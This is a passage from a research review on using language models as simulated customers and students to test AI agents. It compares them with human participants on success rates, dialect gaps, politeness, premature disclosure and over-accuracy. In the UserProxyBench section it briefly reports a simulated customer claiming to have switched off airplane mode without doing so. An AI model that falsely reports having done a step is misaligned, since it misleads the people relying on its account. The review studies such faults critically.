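A developer might use simulated users to find out which customers an agent serves worst. Chen, Zhu and Zheng tested a similar use, in which a company looks for the group that feels most strongly about something. The models inflated the gaps between groups two- to fourfold and identified the wrong group in 50–72% of cases. On the cross-cultural questions, in up to 41% of cases, they also produced large differences where people showed almost none.

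### Real customers in four countries

Survey answers don't show whether an agent would succeed equally often with different groups of customers. *Lost in Simulation* tests this on τ-bench's shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent throughout. Seshadri and colleagues first ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer. They then picked 18 tasks, three at each possible simulated success rate (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%). They removed names and personality cues from the instructions so that human participants would behave as themselves.

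The participants were White Americans who described their everyday English as mostly Standard American English (SAE), Black Americans who described theirs as mostly African American Vernacular English (AAVE), and people in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each group, defined by age and by dialect or country, had about 40 people, except the oldest AAVE speakers, who numbered 22. Each person tried two of the harder tasks and two of the easier ones.

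To compare people with simulated users, the researchers calculated the expected calibration error, the weighted average gap that Zhou and colleagues also used:

ECE = Σ *wᵢ* |*hᵢ* − *sᵢ*|

Here *hᵢ* is the agent's success rate with people at difficulty level *i*, *sᵢ* is its success rate with simulated users at that level, and *wᵢ* is the share of human conversations at that level. The table gives the American results, with the ECE in percentage points.

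| Age | Success rate with SAE speakers (%) | Success rate with AAVE speakers (%) | ECE for SAE speakers | ECE for AAVE speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2 | 41.0 | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2 | 39.9 | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55+ | 52.1 | 33.4 | 14.5 | 20.5 |
| All ages | 50.6 | 39.4 | 11.7 | 20.3 |

The agent's success rate was 11 points lower with AAVE speakers than with SAE speakers. After adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were still about 1.8 times as high for SAE speakers. The gap grew from 8 points among the youngest participants to 19 among the oldest, though the small number of older AAVE speakers makes the last figure uncertain. Among participants aged 18 to 34 in the other countries, the agent succeeded 46.2% of the time in India (ECE 18.9), 43.7% in Nigeria (ECE 17.6) and 43.5% in Kenya (ECE 15.6). The differences in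 success rate between countries were not statistically significant.

The simulated customers had no stated identity, and the agent succeeded with them 50.0% of the time. This is almost the same as its rate with SAE speakers and nearly 11 points above its rate with AAVE speakers. Since the ECE cannot be smaller than the overall gap, the gap for AAVE speakers accounts for at least half of their ECE of 20.3. The ECE of 11.7 for SAE speakers comes almost entirely from errors at particular levels that cancel out in the average.

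Small differences in ECE mean little here because a group of 40 people supplied only about 27 conversations per difficulty level. With samples that small, I roughly calculate that chance alone would produce an ECE of around five points even if the true success rates were identical. The six-point difference between young SAE speakers and Indian participants could easily be noise.

### How much of the error comes from sorting the tasks

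Across all US participants, the ECE was 15.1. People succeeded on 30.8% of the tasks that simulated users never completed, and on 39.0% of those that simulated users completed 60% of the time. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users underestimate success on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on moderately difficult ones.

Part of this pattern may be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme when measured again. A task with a true simulated success rate of 30% fails five times in a row about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). It would then count as one of the hardest tasks, with a measured simulated rate of 0%. If real customers also succeeded 30% of the time, the simulator would appear to underestimate their success by 30 points, even though the true rates were the same.

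The same five runs seem to have been used both to sort the tasks and to calculate the simulated success rates, since the simulated average of 50.0% is exactly what three tasks at each of the six levels would give. Fresh runs after the sorting would remove this problem, but the researchers report none with the standard prompt.

The study doesn't measure the size of the effect, but a rough estimate is possible. If all true success rates were equally likely before the runs, a task with *k* successes in five runs would have an expected rate of (*k* + 1)/7, which is 14% for no successes and 57% for three. But GPT-4o averaged about 68% over all 115 shop tasks, and an equally loose assumption centred on that figure gives 19% and 62%.

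On these assumptions, the underestimate on the hardest tasks shrinks from 31 points to between 11 and 17, so about half or more of it is an artefact of the sorting. The overestimate on the moderately difficult tasks was 21 points and stays between 18 and 23, so luck in sorting hardly explains it, although this overestimate rests on only three tasks. Correcting the hardest level alone would lower the US ECE from 15.1 to about 12 or 13. The corrections would be smaller if most tasks almost always succeed or almost always fail.

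A second result also shows that five runs are too few to establish how difficult a task is. Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customers to be less polite and ran the 18 tasks again. Eleven tasks changed difficulty level, which the researchers take as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt. But with an unchanged prompt, chance would change the level of seven or eight tasks on average even if every original score had been exactly right, and more if some had not.

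None of this affects the gap in success rates between SAE and AAVE speakers, which is measured on human users alone. The sorting may hide part of the gap in calibration, because it inflates the error at the hardest level. Most of the error for SAE speakers aged 35 to 54 was at that level, while the error for AAVE speakers of the same age was spread over all levels.

### What went wrong in the conversations

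Seshadri and colleagues counted four kinds of agent error. The agent made argument errors, taking the right action with the wrong details (such as an exchange for the wrong keyboard), in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers, 25.2% with SAE speakers and 32.2% with simulated users. It left out a required action in 23.0%, 18.5% and 17.8%, respectively. It took unnecessary actions in 5.6% of simulated conversations, less often than with any human group. It failed to give the customer some required information correctly in 31.4% of simulated conversations, compared with 12–24% for the human groups.

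The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with human users, and decided who was responsible for each failure. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures and 24% of the human ones. They blamed the user alone for 40% of the simulated failures and 62% of the human ones. A developer who looked only at simulated failures would work on the agent's execution and might neglect how it handles misunderstandings. The 62% figure may be too high, though, because the participants were carrying out someone else's errand from a written description. A customer who wants a refund is less likely to misunderstand what the refund is for.

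The study cannot show that dialect caused the lower success rate, because the two American groups also differed in race. Conversation length doesn't explain the difference, since both groups took about 15 turns and wrote about 12 words per turn.

Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, isolated the effect of wording by using rules to rewrite the same requests in Indian, Nigerian, Singapore and Black South African English and giving each version to a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra. In a test of conversations with tools, the model succeeded 52.7% of the time with the original wording. The Indian version lowered success by 14.7 points and the Singapore version by 8.7, while the Black South African version made no difference. In a second test, on office email tasks, the Indian version lowered success by only 1.9 points, which could be due to chance, and the Singapore version by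 7.0. Wording alone can therefore disadvantage speakers of some varieties, by an amount that depends heavily on the task.

Style differences within a variety can matter more. Indirect requests, which hint at what the user wants, lowered success by 22.4 points in the first test and 10.7 in the second, mostly because the agent left out actions. The researchers did not test AAVE, and text rewritten by rules may differ from what real speakers type to an agent.

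### Changing the persona and the simulator

Telling the simulator whom to represent had mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues gave simulated customers a typical name and a city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. The ECE fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, rose by 8.6 for Kenyans and barely changed for Nigerians. The researchers sorted the tasks again for each version using five new runs, so these changes partly reflect chance. They noticed no stereotyped language or cultural references in the conversations, which fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that specific topics produce less caricature.

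Changing the model that played the customer shifted the agent's success rate by almost as much as the gap between the two American dialects. On all 115 shop tasks, the same GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the two Claude figures varied by more than three points from run to run. Sonnet 4.5 is newer than the benchmark and its training data may have included the tasks, so the nine-point difference between the Claude models does not necessarily mean that Sonnet 4.5 is a more capable customer.

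## Simulated users who cooperate too readily in conversation

Replacing the model that plays the customer can change an agent's success rate by nine points, possibly because some simulated customers are easier to serve than others. Post-training teaches a model to be polite, clear and helpful, and a model that keeps those habits when it plays a customer will be easier to serve than most people.

### The same tasks with people and with models

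Zhou and colleagues tested this by replacing the simulator with people. Three separate groups, totaling 451 US adults, worked through the same 165 τ-bench tasks (115 in the shop, 50 at the airline). Each participant read the customer's instructions, chatted on a web page with the agent, which was always GPT-5.2, and then filled in a survey about the experience.

The researchers then had 31 models play the same customers with the same agent. Eighteen were proprietary, nine were open, and four had been specially trained to imitate users or sound human.

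A program scored the resemblance by counting features of the customers' messages along four dimensions. Communication style includes the length of messages and the share that contain polite words. Information pattern covers how much the customer says in the first two messages and how many identifiers (order numbers, email addresses) each message contains. Clarification covers expressions of doubt and certainty, questions, and pushback such as "are you sure?". Error reaction covers emotional words, accusations and changes of approach.

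For each feature, the researchers compared the model's average *m* with the human average *h* using the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

Dice = 100 × 2 min(*m*, *h*) / (*m* + *h*)

Each feature's score measures how closely the simulated users' average matches the human average, with 100 meaning the two are identical. A dimension's score is the average of its features' scores. In GPT-4o's case, 49.0% of messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7.

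The Dice score depends only on the ratio of the two averages, so it counts a rare habit as much as a common one and can't detect variance compression.

The User-Sim Index combines the four dimension scores (D1 to D4) with two other measures:

Index = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval] / 6

Eval is 100 minus the average gap between the model's survey answers and people's, with each gap measured as a percentage of the answer scale. The researchers also compared the three human groups with one another to see how high a score real people would get.

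| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Eval | ECE (points) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 11.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 9.6 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 75.1 | 10.1 | 61.7 |
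| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 8.1 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models, almost 17 points below people. More capable models did not consistently score higher. They tended to in OpenAI's GPT series, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13 points below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash. The four specially trained models scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

When the researchers repeated the test on five of the simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, the ranking stayed much the same. However, no people interacted with that second agent, so the check provides little evidence about calibration.

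### How the customers differed

Models differ from people most in style, where no model scored above 60.8 and people scored 87.4. The excess politeness also appears in *Lost in Simulation*, where simulated customers used polite words in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for people. The simulated customers also asked questions about twice as often as people did.

The evidence that simulated users write too much is less consistent. In *Lost in Simulation*, simulated and human customers wrote about the same number of words per message. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), which compared simulated and human users outside customer service, also found messages of similar length. But its simulated users sent messages much more often, frequently to announce what they were about to do, while people mostly did the task in silence.

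Simulated customers also tend to give more information at once than people do. In Zhou and colleagues' 50-task experiment, which tested a rewritten prompt, GPT-5-mini put 43% of its words into its first two messages when using the original prompt, compared with 32% for people. UserLM-8B, one of the specially trained models, included 4.8 identifiers per message, while people included 2.6.

Simulated users can express uncertainty too often or too rarely. GPT-4o did so in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate, even when its instructions were perfectly clear. UserLM-8B did so in only 3.0% of its messages, and used words such as "definitely" about ten times as often as people did.

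In one airline task, a human and GPT-4o each played the customer and reacted differently to a mistake about the booking. When the agent pulled up the wrong booking, the human wrote "Wrong reservation", refused to confirm the changes, and wrote it again. GPT-4o had named a booking that turned out to be for another trip. It apologized and asked for help finding the right one, but still told the agent to add three bags to the wrong booking.

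Across all tasks, GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of its messages, while people did so in 8.4% of theirs. Zhou and colleagues also report that simulated customers used less accusatory language than people did. The evidence on anger is weaker than the evidence on politeness. On the 50 tasks, people used emotional words in only 1.3% of their messages, the same rate as GPT-5-mini with its original prompt. The program that counts these words also doesn't check whether the agent had just made a mistake.

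### How much easier simulated customers are

GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of the tasks with human customers. It did better when most of the general-purpose models played the customer, reaching 77.8% with the easiest one. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". *MIMESIS* (2026), which describes a model trained to play users, also concludes that off-the-shelf models substantially distort how difficult an interaction is.

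The 14-point difference is the largest that Zhou and colleagues found. A simulator can't inflate success by more than its ECE, which was 12.5 points or less for 17 of the 27 general-purpose models. In *Lost in Simulation*, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with Americans, only about five points below its rate with simulated customers.

A simulated user should not be expected to reach an ECE of zero, since even the three human groups differed from one another by 8.1 points. They probably differed because each group supplied only one conversation per task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored 8.1, so by this measure it predicted people's success as well as another group of people did.

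That result does not fit well with the idea that cooperative behaviour explains the inflation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the least human-like customers. In Zhou and colleagues' scores for the 27 general-purpose models, the average of the four behavioural dimensions had almost no correlation (0.03) with the ECE, so models that behaved more like people did not predict the agent's success any better.

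This comparison is crude because the behavioural scores mix habits that could plausibly help an agent, such as giving an order number early, with ones that almost certainly don't, such as using dashes. But it suggests that a tester can't infer calibration from a high behavioural score. The 50-task experiment also suggests this, since the rewritten prompt made the customer less polite and the calibration worse.

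### Simulated users as lenient judges

Some testbeds also ask the simulated user to rate the agent. To test how well such ratings match people's, Zhou and colleagues gave models people's conversations with the agent and asked the same survey questions that the people had answered. The researchers looked most closely at GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was about average.

GPT-5.1 rated the experience of using the agent much more favourably than people did. When asked whether the agent felt human-like, with "no", "partially" and "yes" as the possible answers, it averaged 1.11 steps higher than people, more than half the length of the scale. On a five-point question about using the agent again, its answers were 0.83 steps more favourable. Its overall ratings were higher than people's by 18% of the scale, but it rated task completion slightly lower than they did.

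Part of the difference may come from the web page, which showed participants the agent's intermediate steps. Some of them complained that this made its replies look wordy. But the leniency was general across the models, including newer ones. The best judge of the 31 was Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, with an Eval score of 78.3. It was also the least human-like in style, so judging like a customer is evidently a separate skill from playing one well.

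τ-bench's automatic success check doesn't measure the customer's experience either. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. They rated efficiency, smoothness and overall performance nearly the same for passes and failures.

Customers can be wrong about whether the agent completed the task. A person who asks for a refund to a gift card can't see whether the agent sent it to a credit card instead, and may leave satisfied with a task that failed. In other cases the benchmark's answer key is wrong. Disagreements also arise when the agent correctly refuses a request. When participants said that the agent had failed to help because of the shop's or airline's policy, and had explained this clearly, the official check counted 81% of those conversations as passes. The study doesn't establish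 how many of the disagreements have each cause, so the 70.6% figure doesn't mean that the official success rate is too low by a known amount.

Simulated ratings overstate how happy customers would be. The database check doesn't measure their happiness, so an agent that reaches the right result after exhausting the customer still gets full marks.

### Information the agent did not ask for

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measured how often simulated users obey the τ²-bench rule to wait for the agent's questions. Giving information before the agent asks for it is called premature disclosure. It matters because many tasks are meant to test whether the agent can find out what it needs.

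Jain and Sandhu kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and had seven models play the customer in 375 telecom, airline, shop and banking tasks. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 turned the customer's instructions into four to eight yes-or-no requirements, each tied to an exact passage in the instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the requirements, and Opus 4.8 then checked each conversation against them without knowing which model had played the customer. A simulator's fidelity score is the share of conversations in which it met every requirement. The table gives averages over the four kinds of task.

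| Simulated customer | Agent's success rate (%) | Fidelity score (%) | Cost per conversation (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6 | 86.4 | 5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4 | 77.8 | 18.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.9 | 61.2 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.7 | 84.5 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 72.0 | 75.9 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.0 | 75.2 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.4 | 59.9 | 1.4 |

Changing only the customer moved the agent's success rate by 15.2 points. Each model played each task once, so some of that is luck, but chance alone would typically separate the highest and lowest of seven such averages by no more than about six points. The difference was largest in the shop, at almost 30 points, and smallest in the bank, where the agent did poorly with every customer.

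Changing the model that played the user mattered less in *AppWorld-UL* (2026), which tests agents that use apps on a person's behalf. A GPT-5.5 agent's scores on the benchmark's two measures of success had standard deviations of only 2.2 and 1.4 points across simulators.

In 24.4% of the conversations that the agent completed successfully, the simulated customer had broken its instructions. The most common fault was premature disclosure, with 480 cases, compared with 134 in which the customer strayed from its goal. One telecom customer, played by Qwen3.6-35B, opened by giving a name and phone number before the agent asked for them. Another customer, played by Gemma 4 26B, told the agent that it was switching off airplane mode but never did, and the agent still passed.

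When customers strayed from their goal, the agent's success rate fell by 51.5 points on average. Premature disclosure hardly changed it. The success rate was 4.3 points lower on average in conversations with premature disclosure, but 3.3 points higher in the median comparison. This is surprising if simulated customers are so easy to serve because they disclose information early. GPT-5.5 may be good enough to collect the information itself, in which case a weaker agent might benefit more from early disclosure, but Jain and Sandhu didn't test a second agent.

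However, the agent did less work in successful conversations with customers who disclosed too much, making 1.06 fewer tool calls and asking 0.26 fewer questions. The success rate stays the same, but the task no longer tests everything it was supposed to. A developer who wants to know whether an agent asks the right questions could therefore overestimate the agent, even if the success rate is accurate.

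The fidelity score measures how well a simulated customer follows the benchmark's instructions, which Jain and Sandhu distinguish from how closely it resembles a person. People put 32% of their words in the first two messages, which suggests that real customers also volunteer information. A simulated customer that waited to be asked for each detail would score perfectly but might volunteer less than most people do.

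The checking is also imperfect, since the same model wrote and applied the requirements. On the telecom tasks, a program could verify whether the customer had completed the necessary steps on the phone. The customer had missed a step in 54 of 658 conversations, and in 23 of those Opus 4.8 had found nothing wrong.

### Making simulated users less cooperative

A direct remedy is to make the simulated customers more difficult. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) cites He, Kumar and colleagues' *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (2026), in which simulated users are sceptical, incoherent, impatient or confused, as evidence that such traits lower agents' success rates. This is good evidence that the customer's manner can affect success, which the comparison of 27 models did not show. Such a stress test measures how an agent copes with impatient customers, but a tester who wants the overall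 success rate also needs to know how many customers are impatient, and how impatient they are.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* tries to learn this from human conversations. A program writes up to ten personas for each task. They share the same goal but behave differently, for example by answering only one question at a time or typing in lowercase shorthand. Simulated customers with these personas then talk to an agent. A classifier estimates how human each conversation looks, using 19 features based on Zhou and colleagues' four dimensions, and a second score measures how well the set of personas covers the range of human behaviour. A language model uses both scores to revise the program, and the process repeats.

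On shop tasks with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the customer, this raised the average of the four Dice scores from 35.1 to 76.5, compared with 87.8 for people. In a blind test, 16 annotators read 87 conversations and judged 80.4% of the customers with the new personas to be human, compared with 80.0% of the real people and 46.5% of the default simulated customers. The search produced similarly human-like customers even when it started with only polite, forthcoming, trusting and patient behaviour, so the added friction came from the human data, not the researchers' starting assumptions.

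To test whether training with the new simulated customers helps an agent deal with real people, the researchers trained one version of the agent on conversations with the default simulated customers and another on a mixture that included the new ones. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the version trained on the mixture completed 36.4% of tasks, compared with 29.5% for the other version. It took unwanted actions in 10.2% of chats, compared with 18.6%.

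Those results are encouraging but uncertain. If the chats were split evenly between the two versions, chance alone would produce a difference in success at least that large in about a quarter of such experiments. A task-by-task comparison found a larger advantage, about twice the odds of success. The reduction in unwanted actions is less likely to be due to chance.

### Whether paid role-players are a fair standard

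All these comparisons treat human participants as the standard, but those participants were paid to play customers and sometimes misread their instructions. The failed conversations in *Lost in Simulation* suggest that the agent's lower success rate with people may partly reflect mistakes that real customers wouldn't make.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that playing a customer differs from having a real need. They point out that people and models had the same tasks and the same agent, so a faulty task could not by itself favour either. They also used GPT-5 to screen out participants who had not played the part properly. In a trial on 51 conversations, a researcher accepted 34 of the 36 that GPT-5 accepted, as well as six that it rejected. The three human groups also behaved much alike, which shows that the findings don't depend on one group of participants. But all three groups were role-playing,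 so they could still differ from real customers.

*Lost in Simulation* instead treats the users' mistakes, including ambiguity, misunderstanding and partial compliance, as natural in human conversation. That is partly right, since real customers also misread messages and forget what they were asked.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* changed the procedure for its live chats. Participants received the facts of the case gradually during the conversation, with optional suggestions about what to do next, so they could not recite a script or reveal everything at the start. Another team, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), avoided role-play in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* by using records of real people's work with agents. They treat revealing requirements too early and approving broken work as known faults of simulated users.

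The objection affects the behavioural findings less than the success rates. Participants had the customer's details in front of them, as the models did, but gave them out in smaller pieces. Role-play probably understates real frustration, because someone with no money at stake has less reason to get angry than a customer about to lose a refund. Payment could distort the results the other way, since participants in a hurry to finish may write shorter messages with fewer pleasantries than real customers. Haste seems less likely to explain a threefold difference in politeness.

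The objection is serious for the success rates. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent failed in 36.4% of conversations with people and 22.2% of those with the easiest simulated customer. If these failures had the same mix of causes as those in *Lost in Simulation*, which used a different agent, the agent would have been wholly or partly to blame in about 13% of conversations with people and about 11% of those with the simulated customer. Nearly all of the 14-point gap would then come from mistakes by the human customers. Neither study measured how many of those mistakes real customers would also make, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain with them.

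### Customers who can say no

A deeper form of the objection is that role-play removes the customer's choice. Chen (2026) argues in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* that a participant told to book a flight never really decides against it. Comparing simulated users with role-players therefore can't show whether the simulated users lose interest as real customers do.

Chen used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents seeking a partner for a son or daughter. The customer paid in 793 of them. For a sample of 374, Chen cut off the transcript at several points and had Claude write the customer's next message. In a separate step, a language model placed the real and simulated messages on a five-stage scale, from resisting (0) to deciding to buy (4).

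The customers Claude simulated were too eager, by 0.40 of a stage when the real customer didn't buy and by 0.09 when the real customer did. Among the non-buyers, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. In one case, the real customer wrote "Busy", while the simulated one asked the price. A simulator based on DeepSeek's model showed the same pattern.

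Chen then told Claude that it could be uninterested, curt or impatient. With this instruction, Claude's simulated non-buyers were 0.10 of a stage too eager and its simulated buyers were 0.19 of a stage too reluctant. The difference between the two groups' errors barely changed, from 0.30 to 0.29, and Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other.

The standard behind that conclusion is too strict. Suppose that after identical conversations, half the customers write "Busy" and leave, and the other half ask the price and later buy. A perfect simulator would give each reply half the time, because it couldn't tell from the conversation which kind of customer it was simulating. It would seem too eager compared with the customers who left and too reluctant compared with those who bought. The simulator's error will therefore differ between the groups, and the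 average error over both is a fairer test. By that measure the instruction worked well, moving the average error from 0.24 of a stage too eager to 0.04 of a stage too reluctant.

Without the instruction, simulated customers were more eager than real ones, which shows that over-cooperation is not just an artefact of comparing models with role-players. The gap was largest after the agent made a sales pitch, when real customers seemed to be considering the purchase in 45.3% of cases and simulated ones in 75.2%. After a neutral question, the difference was about one percentage point. A company that tested its sales agent on these simulated customers would conclude that pitching works far better than it does.

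## Simulated users who know too much and choose too rationally

Post-trained models keep their knowledge, as well as their politeness, when they simulate people. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) found that simulated people give correct answers that most real people would not know, a fault they called the hyper-accuracy distortion. They found this while trying to replicate four well-known experiments with OpenAI's models from 2022 and early 2023.

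### Four classic experiments

Each simulated participant had only a title and a surname, such as Ms. Huang, and the model completed a written record of what that person did. The first experiment was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The most capable of the five models in this test, text-davinci-002, accepted nearly every offer of half or more and few offers of a dollar or less, much as people do. In the second experiment, the same model tended to judge sentences such as "As Henry whittled the stick that was long and bumpy broke in half" ungrammatical. These sentences are grammatical, but people also have trouble with them. The third experiment was Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, in which an experimenter orders participants to give a stranger (an actor) increasingly strong electric shocks. Of 100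 simulated participants, 75 continued to the strongest shock, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40.

In these three experiments, the larger models came closer to people than the smaller ones did. In the fourth, they were further away. It tested the wisdom of crowds, the finding that the median of many guesses is often closer to the truth than most of the guesses. The researchers asked the models ten general-knowledge questions under 1,500 different names. For five of the questions, they had answers from 52 people in an earlier study. The table gives the median answer to four of these five, with the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the answers) in brackets.

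| Question | Correct answer | People | GPT-3 before post-training | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bones in an adult's body | 206 | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (0) |
| Melting point of aluminium (°C) | 660 | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) |
| Earth days in a year on Mars | 687 | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 687 (0) |
| Speed of sound in air (m/s) | 343 | 333 (884) | 348 (365) | 340 (0) |

An interquartile range of zero means that at least half of the simulated participants gave the same answer. The slightly older text-davinci-003's median answer was exactly right on all ten questions. Many people, by contrast, evidently assume that a year on Mars is as long as one on Earth. A science tutor could correct that mistake, but GPT-4's simulated participants rarely make it.

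### Whether training for truthfulness is the cause

Aher and colleagues suspected that training models to be truthful made their answers too accurate. Consistent with this, GPT-3 without that training gave widely scattered answers, as people did. The evidence was only suggestive, since OpenAI had not published how its models differed. Training also can't bring out an answer the model doesn't know, and the three smallest models were far off, with median melting points of 163, 133 and 6 degrees.

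Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, compared models with nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. They calculated the probability that models from three open families assigned to each human response before and after post-training. Post-training lowered this probability in almost every comparison. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-following training and 0.14 for reasoning training. But the instruction-following effect grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. Reasoning tasks were among the worst affected, perhaps because people use rules of thumb where training rewards the correct answer.

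The loss of variety doesn't fully explain this. If post-training had only made models give their most common answers more often, those answers would have matched people's choices as often as before, but they didn't.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found a more mixed result across 45 models and 20 human datasets. Instruction training improved predictions of how a group's answers would divide when most people agreed, but worsened them when people were most evenly split. However, the researchers asked the trained models to state percentages for the whole group. A model may correctly report that a third of pupils miss a question and still answer that question correctly every time it plays a pupil. Binz and colleagues' measure is closer to what a simulated user has to do.

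Undoing post-training would not be enough. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that models without post-training also struggle to "unknow" things. They reproduce many typical human errors, but usually less often than people make them.

### Why it is hard to play a novice

Giving a model a persona changes how likely each continuation is, but it doesn't remove anything the model learned in training. When a model plays a ten-year-old, its most likely answer to a factual question is often still the correct one. To play the child well, the model would have to identify what a ten-year-old doesn't know and make the mistakes that ten-year-olds make instead.

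According to *StudentSim* (2026), when a capable model is asked to play a learner who knows only part of a subject, its habits of reasoning and helping override that description. Education researchers call this the competence paradox. Teachers have complained that simulated students are too attentive and that their speech is too sophisticated.

Simulated users can also deny knowing something and still be influenced by it. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) told simulated survey respondents that they had never heard of certain items, such as psyllium husk, a food supplement. The researchers asked two of the models directly, 96 times each, whether they knew the items, and the respondents never said they did. Yet on a seven-point scale, respondents across five models rated items with a good record 0.32 points higher than invented ones with similar names, such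 as "Psyllyer humb". They rated household chemicals with known hazards about half a point lower than invented equivalents.

The study had no human respondents for comparison. People who have never heard of psyllium husk might also prefer it to Psyllyer humb, perhaps just because they know the word "husk", so leaked knowledge may not explain the whole gap. But a tester can't establish that a simulated user is ignorant by asking it what it knows.

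### Pupils who make too few mistakes

Reading tests offer a cleaner comparison, because the text contains the information needed to answer. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compares six models with 1,198 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 on the same questions. The prompt described a typical fifth-grader and added that the student might not always answer correctly. The pupils got 31% of the questions wrong, while the models got between 1.5% and 4.4% wrong. Random guessing produced a distribution of scores closer to the pupils' than any of the models did.

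One of the two models told to act as a below-average student largely ignored the instruction. When the researchers instead made randomly chosen correct answers incorrect until the average score matched the pupils', the mistakes fell on the wrong questions. They had more success making the model note down at most four facts from the text and then answer without seeing it again. With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, this reduced the gap in average score between simulated and real pupils from 28.5 percentage points to 3.1. But the correlation between question difficulty for simulated and real pupils was only 0.30, compared with 0.90 between two groups of real pupils. Random guessing reached 0.41, probably because questions that are hard to guess were also hard for the pupils.

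In *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators*, Leong, Tomlin and Linzen (2026) found a similar mismatch in adults. They invented facts about imaginary things, such as a fruit called the mirelon, so nobody could know the answers beforehand. The 201 participants heard short passages and answered 46.7% of the questions exactly right. Restating each fact in different words raised this by 10.6 points, and adding a passage about a similar thing lowered it by 5.2.

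Models that were only prompted to answer like people were too accurate, and neither change affected them much. Some models with an artificial memory limit matched people's average, but they made different errors. They mostly left out true statements, whereas people also accepted false ones, in 28.7% of their answers. Part of the difference may arise because people listened once while the models read a transcript. Even so, a tutor or voice assistant that repeats an important point gains almost nothing when tested with prompted simulated users, and its designer may conclude that the repetition is a waste of time.

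### Pupils who correct themselves too easily

A pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger will work out 82 − 25 as 63 instead of 57. A good tutor has to find this misconception, because telling the pupil to try again may not help. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested whether simulated students need the right explanation. They gave seven models a problem and a wrong answer to defend, followed by one of three kinds of feedback. Targeted feedback addressed the misconception behind the answer, misaligned feedback addressed a different one, and generic feedback only pointed out that the answer was wrong. Their selective flip score is

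SFS = *F*ₜ − (*F*ₘ + *F*g)/2

where *F*ₜ, *F*ₘ and *F*g are the shares of students who switch to the correct answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. A score of 1 means that only the right explanation works, and 0 that it works no better than the others.

On arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B switched to the correct answer 96% of the time after targeted feedback, 94% after misaligned feedback and 93% after generic feedback, for a score of 0.02. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.09. In a test with these simulated students, a tutor that always misdiagnosed them would look almost as good as one that always diagnosed them correctly.

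The study had no comparison group of real pupils. Some pupils would surely spot a slip when told to look again, so the ideal score is probably below 1. The prompt also gave the model the wrong answer without the misconception behind it. In a follow-up, though, several models first explained the faulty reasoning coherently and still abandoned it as soon as they received feedback. Further training on examples of selective correction raised one small model's score by 0.555, so the fault is not inherent in language models.

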